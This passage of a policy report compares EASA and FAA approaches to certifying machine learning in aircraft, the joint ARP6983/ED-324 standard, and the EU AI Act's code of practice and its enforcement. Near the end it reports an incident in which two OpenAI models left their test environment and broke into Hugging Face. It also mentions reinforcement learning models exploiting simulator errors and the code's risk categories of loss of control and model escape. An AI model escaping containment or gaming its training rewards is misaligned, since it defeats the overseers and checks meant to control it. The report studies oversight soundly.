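The second proposal could affect how much freedom companies have in choosing how to comply. EASA's terms of reference list 17 existing or planned sets of rules for amendment, covering subjects from aircraft design to ground handling. If those rules simply require companies to comply with the DS.AI specifications, the specifications will become close to mandatory, but companies will have more room to propose alternatives if the rules set an objective and treat the specifications as one way to meet it. It is hard to tell how flexible the system will be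 until EASA publishes the text.

The statutes above the guidance may also change. Later in November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. The AI Act had taken effect less than sixteen months earlier, and EASA was still consulting on the first guidance under the two statutes.

### What EASA has left out for now

The draft applies to Levels 1 and 2. It covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm looks for patterns without labels. The requirements exclude several important technologies, although the training company CAE described them to Halldale as "technology-independent".

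EASA told Halldale that certified systems may not continue learning during operation. Developers must train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. Operators then monitor the model in service for declining performance. Without this restriction, a model could change after every flight and soon differ from the one EASA had approved. But the restriction also means that a model can't adapt to new conditions until its developer has collected the data, retrained it and completed the change process.

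EASA is also limiting how critical the first systems can be. According to 120magl, the draft excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic, as well as hybrid AI (which combines different techniques) with a high safety impact. The assurance levels for AI run from AL2 to AL6. There is no AL1, which is consistent with excluding the most critical systems.

Excluding the most dangerous functions from the guidance is a sensible way to keep the safety objective fixed while the methods are immature. EASA does not have to claim that a neural network is as safe as conventional software in those functions. But the exclusion depends on someone correctly rating how severe a failure would be. If they underrate it, as Boeing did with MCAS, a dangerous AI system could fall within the permitted range.

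AI tools used on the ground create a related problem. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA holds that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without such a check should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. The draft excludes AI verification tools that have no independent human check.

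### Issue 3 and large language models

EASA released the proposed third edition of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In Issue 2, EASA had promised a document on Level 3 within two years, so even the draft was about three months late. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with a remote or absent human user.

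In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and receives rewards for good results. This makes the training data harder to judge, because the model's actions determine what data it collects, usually in a simulator. Developers have to show that the simulator resembles the real world closely enough, and that the model has not learned to exploit an error in the simulator.

Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic, which engineers can inspect more easily than machine-learning models. EASA observed in 2024 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards symbolic methods. The evidence a regulator demands can therefore influence companies' choice of technology, even when the regulator tries not to favour one.

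EASA's treatment of large language models is less clear. Issue 2 classed them as hybrid AI and left them for a later edition. Waller's slides inviting comments on the NPA, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, used the same classification. EASA says that Issue 3 completes the technical scope planned in its second roadmap, which includes hybrid AI. But its announcement does not name language models among the additions, and at its AI conference that September EASA presented them as a subject of research. A company that wanted to put a language model in a cockpit would still have no accepted method to follow. If the NPA uses the same classification, it would exclude any language model with a high safety impact.

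### The pilots' objections

The strongest public criticism comes from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots. The ECA told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It considers systems whose reasoning nobody can follow unsuitable for safety-critical work, and wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system.

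EASA partly agrees, since it also demands explainability and says AI cannot lower safety expectations. But Level 2 systems take automatic decisions under human oversight, which the ECA's position would seem to rule out, and Level 3 goes much further. Pilots have an obvious interest in staying in charge, but that alone is a poor reason to dismiss the objection, because they also have direct experience of what happens when designers expect a crew to rescue a failing system.

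The ECA also says airlines and manufacturers should train models on data that pilots generate, such as flight records, only with pilots' collective consent, and should compensate pilots for any commercial benefit. It opposes using the data to punish pilots, which could discourage them from reporting mistakes.

Better test methods could resolve some of these concerns, particularly those about opaque models, but not the disagreement over whether an AI system should have any authority in the cockpit. That disagreement is about what the rules should achieve, and EASA would be deciding it in guidance that neither the Parliament nor the Council has to approve.

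## The American case-by-case route and the joint industry standard for machine learning

The FAA has published much less guidance on machine learning than EASA. It prefers to agree with one applicant at a time on what evidence is needed, and to generalise later. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the American strategy "applications-first" and the European one "standards-first". A joint committee has been working since 2019 on a standard that both regulators could accept, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software.

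### Why the usual evidence fails for neural networks

With a neural network, engineers can still write a top-level requirement, such as recognising a runway from three kilometres away, but they do not write the more detailed requirements below it, because the training data take their place. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, describes the links between the levels as broken. The designer cannot derive detailed requirements for the network's thousands of weights, or show that the weights cover the higher-level requirement.

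DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network. Engineers can trace that program to a description of the network and check that it does the arithmetic correctly, but they can't trace the description to the network's purpose.

Coverage testing fails for a related reason. The program behind a simple network repeats one calculation for every neuron. It multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the results, then passes on the sum if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. A single image makes the program run every line. The main decision is whether a sum is positive. In a network of 300 neurons, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same image tests both outcomes. Because that decision contains only one condition, the image also satisfies MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in DO-178C.

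A network's mistakes lie in its weights, which the coverage score doesn't measure, so the engineers would get the same perfect score if they replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

Neural networks also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour at all.

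These problems matter less for software whose failure would do little harm. Level D does not require structural coverage, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning system can meet all of that level's objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study from the Technical University of Munich, describes a system that reaches Level C by having two dissimilar networks read the same airport signs. Aircraft designers have long used this kind of redundancy, but it helps only if the two networks fail on different signs. If both learned from similar images, both might misread a sign half covered in snow.

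### Learned AI and learning AI

An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the FAA write a roadmap to reduce companies' uncertainty about how to use AI in aircraft. In the roadmap, the FAA concluded that its existing binding rules for aircraft systems would probably be adequate for the first AI products. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function and require designers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The FAA relied on the same rules when software first entered aircraft designs. On this view, the binding rules can stay as they are, and only the methods of complying with them need new work. EASA, by contrast, plans to change binding rules as well.

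The conclusion applies only to what the FAA calls "learned" AI, meaning a model that developers train beforehand and that stays fixed in service. Developers may retrain it, but each new version needs its own safety assurance before release. "Learning" AI keeps changing while it operates, so nobody could assess every version, and the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks learning AI may require new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification. In 2024 it expected the subject to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

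Some developers want to update a trained model periodically without repeating the full certification. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation described this as a "sweet spot between static and self-learning systems" at an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). This approach would help aviation keep pace with better models, but regulators and industry would first have to agree how large a change can be before it needs a new assessment.

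The roadmap also says not to describe AI as if it were human. The FAA accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions but objects to calling it a copilot, because that wording would blur who is responsible. It holds the designer responsible for the system's performance unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

The FAA planned to start with low-risk functions and build general policy from them in stages. It would first use issue papers to settle individual projects, then set out stable policy for particular uses in "certification position papers", due in early 2026. Advisory Circulars would follow at no fixed date. The FAA also planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024. In one, it would tell applicants to disclose early any use of AI, including AI that helps write their documents, and would commit to direct involvement in these projects. Early disclosure would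 help prevent a repeat of the MCAS case, in which Boeing did not treat the function as novel.

It is unclear whether the FAA has kept to this timetable. Head (2025) reported that it was preparing an Automation Framework, with principles and definitions for approving highly automated aircraft, but the framework covers automation generally. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Research has also been slow to reach the public. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which evaluates current methods of checking these systems, came out in June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024.

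### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The best-documented American project is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional program can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. According to Evans, Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the project's goal was "to test the certification path itself".

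Collins and the FAA treated the function as Level D because it only gives advice. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot still decides whether to follow it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the process went as follows:

1. Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's structure, its intended use and its operational design domain.
2. The paper also explained how Collins had collected and prepared the training data, and which training tools and settings it had used.
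3. Collins added test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.
4. The FAA and Collins agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

Although the network was only one component of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its requirements, and it did not need a new regulation. The published account gives only the kinds of evidence, not how accurate the network had to be, so a competitor would still have to negotiate the accuracy requirement.

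The function was also unusually easy to check. Collins already had a conventional way to calculate the answer, and could presumably compare the network with it on any number of simulated flights. A network that looks for runways has no such reference, because a person has to decide what each image contains. The FAA names three typical uses of AI in aircraft: solving equations efficiently, recognising features of an image, and perceiving the surroundings. Recommended Cruise Level solves equations, so it is good evidence that the procedure can handle a neural network but weak evidence that anyone knows how to certify machine vision. One of the paper's authors works for Collins, as does Ford, so most of the favourable judgements come from the company itself.

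Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. That is quick compared with writing a standard, but slow for a simple function with the lowest level of risk that still requires evidence. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the procedure. The bill is mainly about electric air taxis and similar aircraft, and was still pending in August 2026.

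### Seven years of work on a joint standard

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing the joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their committee began by listing the problems with existing standards in a 61-page "statement of concerns", published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE had wanted it within six months, but it did not appear until April 2021. AIN (2021) reported that the document surveyed AI techniques, assessed how far current standards applied to them, and proposed a staged plan for a new standard.

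The statement covers the problems of traceability and explanation, and adds others. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary tests are less likely to find. A model's errors are also probabilistic, while the conventional systems around it are designed for deterministic behaviour.

Writing the standard itself has taken much longer:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2019 | SAE and EUROCAE set up the committee |
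| 30 April 2021 | SAE publishes the statement of concerns |
| December 2023 | The committee discusses draft 5B at its 24th full meeting |
| 7 April 2025 | SAE's first ballot closes, with about 1,800 comments |
| 1 August 2025 | EUROCAE opens a 45-day consultation; the committee is aiming for publication in June 2026 |
| June 2026 | EUROCAE's annual report still lists the standard as under development |
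| 31 December 2026 | Current target date |

The committee gave the June 2026 target in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The standard is still unpublished, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with the December target. The accompanying report on use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. That delay matters because the use cases are supposed to show companies how to apply the standard.

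Reaching consensus among so many people is slow. SAE Update (2024) reports that about 40 members attended the December 2023 meeting in Brazil and more than 100 joined online, and it mentions years of work on resolving conflicting views. The 1,800 ballot comments were almost 15 times as many as EASA received when it consulted on recognising DO-178C.

The first edition covers only supervised learning models that stay fixed in service. It stops at Level C because committee members could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B, so developers cannot use the standard if the safety analysis shows that a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee has left information security and human factors to separate groups, and plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second edition.

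Within those limits, the draft is designed to change existing practice as little as possible. It introduces a "machine learning constituent", a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers apply the new learning process to this unit, then use DO-178C for the software that implements it. They also have to check that the model performs as it did in training once it is part of the larger system, because testing each piece of software separately would not reveal a difference.

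Companies, regulators and universities all contribute, but people from industry hold the leading positions. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales are the two chairs. The secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, works for the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, and an older copy of the EUROCAE page lists his employer as Collins Aerospace. The document editor, David Redman, comes from AVSI, an industry research cooperative. These people understand the technology, and their companies will also have to pay for the evidence the standard requires.

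### Measuring the model or checking how developers built it

At an FAA meeting in March 2024, NASA researcher Neogi asked what would be sufficient evidence that a machine-learning component meets its requirements (*Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, 2024). The FAA and the committee have given different answers.

The FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. It has told companies that it expects them to set requirements for six characteristics, listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not Collins's evidence.

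| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish | Example for a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data | Average difference from the altitude that the conventional program calculates |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | Its recommendation if someone enters an impossible aircraft weight |
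| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Typical error on flights that it has not seen |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the error is below 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much a change in the input changes the output | Whether one degree of temperature moves the recommendation by thousands of feet |
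| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Whether the data include heavy aircraft and strong winds |

This approach follows from the FAA's view of a trained model. In its roadmap, the FAA calls the model "just a mathematical function" and says that turning it into software is an entirely traditional task. Engineers can measure a function directly, whatever method produced it. Nobody has established how much each process requirement in DO-178C reduces the chance of failure, and the FAA's position also avoids this old weakness.

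The committee defended its draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE argued that developers would still set performance and data-quality requirements for the whole system, and that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour. They said developers would need more evidence where failures would be more serious, and that excluding the most critical systems would limit the risk from a new technology. The committee also called its approach "performance-based", arguing that safety in machine learning is a matter of whether a model meets set performance thresholds.

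An applicant needs both measurements and development records. Measurements cannot be relied on alone, because only the records would reveal that a developer had tuned the model to the final test or left gaps in the data. But good records cannot establish that a particular model is accurate. The remaining practical disagreement is therefore over whether a regulator should approve a carefully developed model whose performance is hard to measure.

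The answer may depend on how rare failures have to be. The bound of about 3 ÷ *n* for error-free test images also applies to *n* independent hours of operation without a failure. Under the airliner guidance, Level D would need about 3,000 such hours and Level C about 300,000. A simulator could supply that many for a function like Recommended Cruise Level, though realistic camera images would be much harder to produce. Level B would need about 30 million hours and Level A about three billion. Measurement, which the FAA prefers, is therefore most practical at Levels C and D, the two the standard covers. At higher levels, regulators would have to rely more on process, safeguards around the model, or mathematical proof.

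EASA's main worry is timing. It wants to use the standard in its rulemaking on AI, but it had already consulted on its first formal proposal while the standard was still a draft. EASA also wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, to cover the whole development of a model, and to reflect experience from a wide range of companies. Gathering that experience takes time, which conflicts with EASA's need to have the standard soon.

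Neither regulator has to accept the standard in full. As it does with ASTM's standards, the FAA could accept this one with changes, such as extra requirements based on its six characteristics. But if EASA accepted the standard unchanged, a company selling in both markets would have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

### What each route has cost in time

The two regulators are more alike than the labels suggest, and differ mostly in how much general guidance they want before approving products. EASA also handles early applications through special conditions, and in September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first approvals by the end of that year. The FAA takes part in the joint committee and intends to use consensus standards where suitable.

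Europe's approach gives companies more warning, because a developer can read EASA's concept paper before choosing a design. But it has taken more than six years of work and has not yet produced an accepted method. It also risks settling on detailed objectives before anyone has much experience of meeting them, as with the generalisation bounds that are too loose for demanding uses.

The FAA started later and published its roadmap more than four years after EASA's. The Air Current, an aviation news service, judged that the FAA had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA", but welcomed the roadmap for clarifying the agency's position. The American approach has tested the evidence on a real function and produced an agreed method for it in little more than a year, but only for one applicant at Level D. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods "creates barrier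 to market adoption".

The joint standard was supposed to combine the advantages of both routes, but has so far been slower than either. If it appears on 31 December 2026, it will have taken at least seven years and will still exclude the most critical functions. In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might have common methods for highly critical learned AI in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. The committee has yet to agree on Levels A and B, so the early end of that range looks unlikely.

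Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest an interim remedy that would take less work. Regulators could publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI, and EASA could do the same with its Certification Review Items. Later applicants would then know what evidence regulators had already accepted. The first applicant would have to let competitors benefit from work it had paid for, so regulators would probably need to agree with it at the start of a project which parts they could publish.

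## The EU AI Act's code of practice and technical standards

The EU's AI Act is probably the closest existing counterpart for frontier AI to aviation's combination of binding rules and revisable guidance. It places a few general duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models and put them on the market. The technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which can change without new legislation. Aircraft are largely outside the Act because Article 108 leaves them to aviation law.

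The Act has a similar structure for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail for these systems. The code for advanced models came out about ten weeks late, but before the duties it supports took effect. The standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support.

### The binding duties

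Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and which could therefore do serious harm across the EU. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
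- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure

Article 55's objectives are binding but vaguer than aviation's. The airliner rule requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, while Article 55 does not define an acceptable level of risk in words or numbers. Much more therefore depends on the code of practice and technical standards.

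The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computing power.

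### What each route gives a provider

The Act offers several ways to show compliance. What it calls a "presumption of conformity" is the same thing as aviation's presumption of compliance.

| Route | Who writes it | Legal benefit | What a provider must show if it does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance with the duties that the standard covers | That it meets those duties in another way |
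| Common specification (Article 41) | The Commission | The same presumption | That its solution is at least equivalent |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts, with input from industry and others | The provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption | That it has adequate alternative means |

A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, much as the FAA announces in the *Federal Register* which ASTM standards it accepts. As a fallback, under Article 41 as adopted in 2024, the Commission may write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A provider that does not follow a common specification must show that its alternative is equivalent, as an airline must when it departs from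 EASA's published method.

Frontier developers can't use either of these routes yet. The Commission's main request for AI standards concerned high-risk systems, so the code is the only official method of showing compliance with Article 55.

The code has less legal force than is sometimes assumed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the preamble to the law that amended the AI Act in 2026 states that codes do not grant a presumption of compliance, although Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*, a commentary by a law firm, tells companies that signing should bring one. The 2026 law also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The code's status is therefore closer to that of an FAA Advisory Circular,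 or of EASA's methods for airlines, than to that of methods under the aircrew rules, where following the method establishes compliance.

Signing still has practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission focuses on whether signatories are keeping their commitments. Providers that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, knows less about how those providers comply. The Act also requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

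### What a signatory has to do

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk. A company that signs it and wants to release a new model would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. It must complete the internal approval of this document at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval, and reassess the framework at least once a year.
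2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
3. It tests the model, works out how each kind of harm could come about, and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
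4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If they are not, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again.
5. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
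6. After release, it monitors the model and gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

Under the code, the AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report before the model goes on sale. It may let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version arrives without delay. A model may therefore have millions of users before an official has read the case for releasing it. An airliner, by contrast, cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified the design, so a mistake in the manufacturer's analysis can be found before anyone relies on it.

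The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

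European aviation law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for airlines in a binding rule. The AI Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay" and leaves the specific deadlines to the code of practice. Deadlines are easier to change there, but a company that has not signed the code can argue that a different deadline is fast enough.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the signatory defines "risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. A company might say that a model in the lowest tier gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a search engine, one in the next tier could guide a trained chemist past common mistakes, and one in the highest could lead a beginner through the whole process. The tiers must be measurable, and the model under assessment must fall short of at least one of them. The company then decides which tiers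 are acceptable with which safeguards, and justifies its decision to the AI Office.

Aviation regulators have the same task. An aircraft manufacturer proposes how severe a failure would be, as Boeing did with MCAS, but it does not choose how often a catastrophic failure may happen. Under the code, the developer proposes both the measurement and the limit. Two signatories could therefore follow the code faithfully and accept quite different levels of risk. The AI Office can challenge a limit it thinks too generous, but it has no published figure to cite.

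This choice is defensible because aviation regulators could base their limit on accident rates, while nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. A number written in 2025 might have seemed more precise than it was. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, praises the text as "very outcome focused", with room for new ways to achieve its goals. That description fits most of the code's technical measures. But if each company sets its own acceptance criteria, the outcome is to some extent flexible as well as the method.

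### Where a signatory may substitute its own measures

The code most clearly allows substitution in its security provisions. An appendix lists protective measures and the objective behind each group. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and must justify the change in its Model Report. Unlike an airline with an alternative method, the signatory can make the change before explaining it. Because the code states the objectives, signatories don't have to guess what a substitute must achieve, whereas companies following DO-178C often do.

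For many other tasks, the code requires only that methods be "appropriate" or "at least state-of-the-art", without prescribing a technique. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what most providers already do. If researchers invent a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, signatories may therefore have to use it even if nobody revises the code. A major improvement in test methods can also oblige a signatory to update an existing Model Report. DO-178C prescribes particular coverage tests and has no similar provision.

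This keeps the code current, but it leaves each signatory to judge which methods count as state of the art on a given date, because the code doesn't list them. The signatory records its reasons and shows them to the AI Office on request. The lesser standard of "best practice" depends even more on the industry, since the code defines it as whatever providers of these models accept as best.

Signatories can also reduce the work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on simple capability tests and raise no materially different risk scenario. The company must also know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. This avoids repeating work for minor versions, but it relies on the same kind of comparison that failed when Boeing treated MCAS as familiar. The earlier model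 can be one that the company released before the code existed and that was never assessed under it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A few of the code's details are fixed and may become outdated. For example, signatories must protect their models against threats that include attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. As AI tools make hacking cheaper, a much smaller group could reach that level, and the same budget could fund a much stronger attack.

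A signatory to the code must define who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. The code presumes that it has done so if it follows a specified arrangement, suitably adapted to its risks. Under this arrangement, for example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. This should help companies that want to know what to do, although each extra layer of guidance makes it harder for a company with an unusual structure to organise itself differently.

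### How the code can change

The AI Office must encourage and facilitate revision of the code as appropriate. It says it will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. A two-year interval would be shorter than the gap before any recent revision of DO-178, and slightly longer than the FAA's average of about 20 months between acceptances of the ASTM standards for small aeroplanes. Two years is a long time in AI, so the code's references to the state of the art probably matter more than the formal reviews.

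The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter also wanted the code to be updated more quickly. They recommended regular updates, continuous guidance from the AI Office and, in "very rare and exceptional cases", emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The European Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. It can issue guidance in the meantime.

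A revision also needs companies willing to sign it. The AI Office will send signatories any new text and invite them to sign it, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. EASA, by contrast, can adopt an accepted method even if manufacturers dislike it. A company that leaves the code is still bound by Article 55, which limits its bargaining power. But the AI Office will want to keep the large developers as signatories, and they can threaten to leave if they find a revision too demanding.

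### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected to other parts of the code, especially the copyright provisions, which it called overreach. It must show by other means that it complies with the duties those parts cover. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

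Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission holds that the code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet the ones they already have.

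Nobody can fine Meta, which declined to sign, simply for missing the code's 5-day deadline or leaving out the six-monthly report. But a provider that does not sign must still report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the code's. The voluntary code thus becomes the benchmark even for a company that rejects it, as accepted methods do in aviation.

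The near-complete list of American signatories suggests that most developers think this bargain worthwhile, but it may also mean that the code requires little they were not already doing. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described how its existing work on safety, security and transparency fitted the code. An outside review would be more informative than the company's own account.

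### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It promised that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's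 first requests for information*, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before enforcement began.

The AI Office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

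The EU system's main weakness is probably staffing, because letting companies choose their own methods requires officials who can tell when a choice is bad. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The code's chairs and vice-chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment, and warned that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. The FAA had 45 people supervising Boeing alone, and they still missed the danger of MCAS.

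After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from "a company blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The code does not require companies to publish their incident reports, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

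### How late standards delayed the law

In May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. The standards were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

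The committee missed the deadline. It had to turn broad legal terms into testable requirements for products as different as medical devices and recruitment software, and to reach a consensus among national delegations. It also started before legislators had settled the Act's text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and letting drafts that had passed public consultation skip the final vote. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

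| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | Amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone systems |
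| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

In July 2026, Parliament and the Council adopted the European Commission's proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, with changes. It was the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and it took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Its preamble says those duties were postponed because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

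The duties did not legally depend on the standards, so a company could have shown in its own way that its system was accurate and secure enough. But thousands of companies would each have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy meant, without knowing whether the authorities would agree. The legislators concluded that this would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

As a fallback, the Commission could write common specifications if the standards bodies missed their deadline, but according to the amending law, these were late too. Writing them would have required the same scarce expertise, and the Commission may have been reluctant to duplicate work that seemed close to completion.

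The delay will have effects beyond 2028. Under the Act's transitional rule, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems as they are, and the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems gives more products time to qualify for the exemption.

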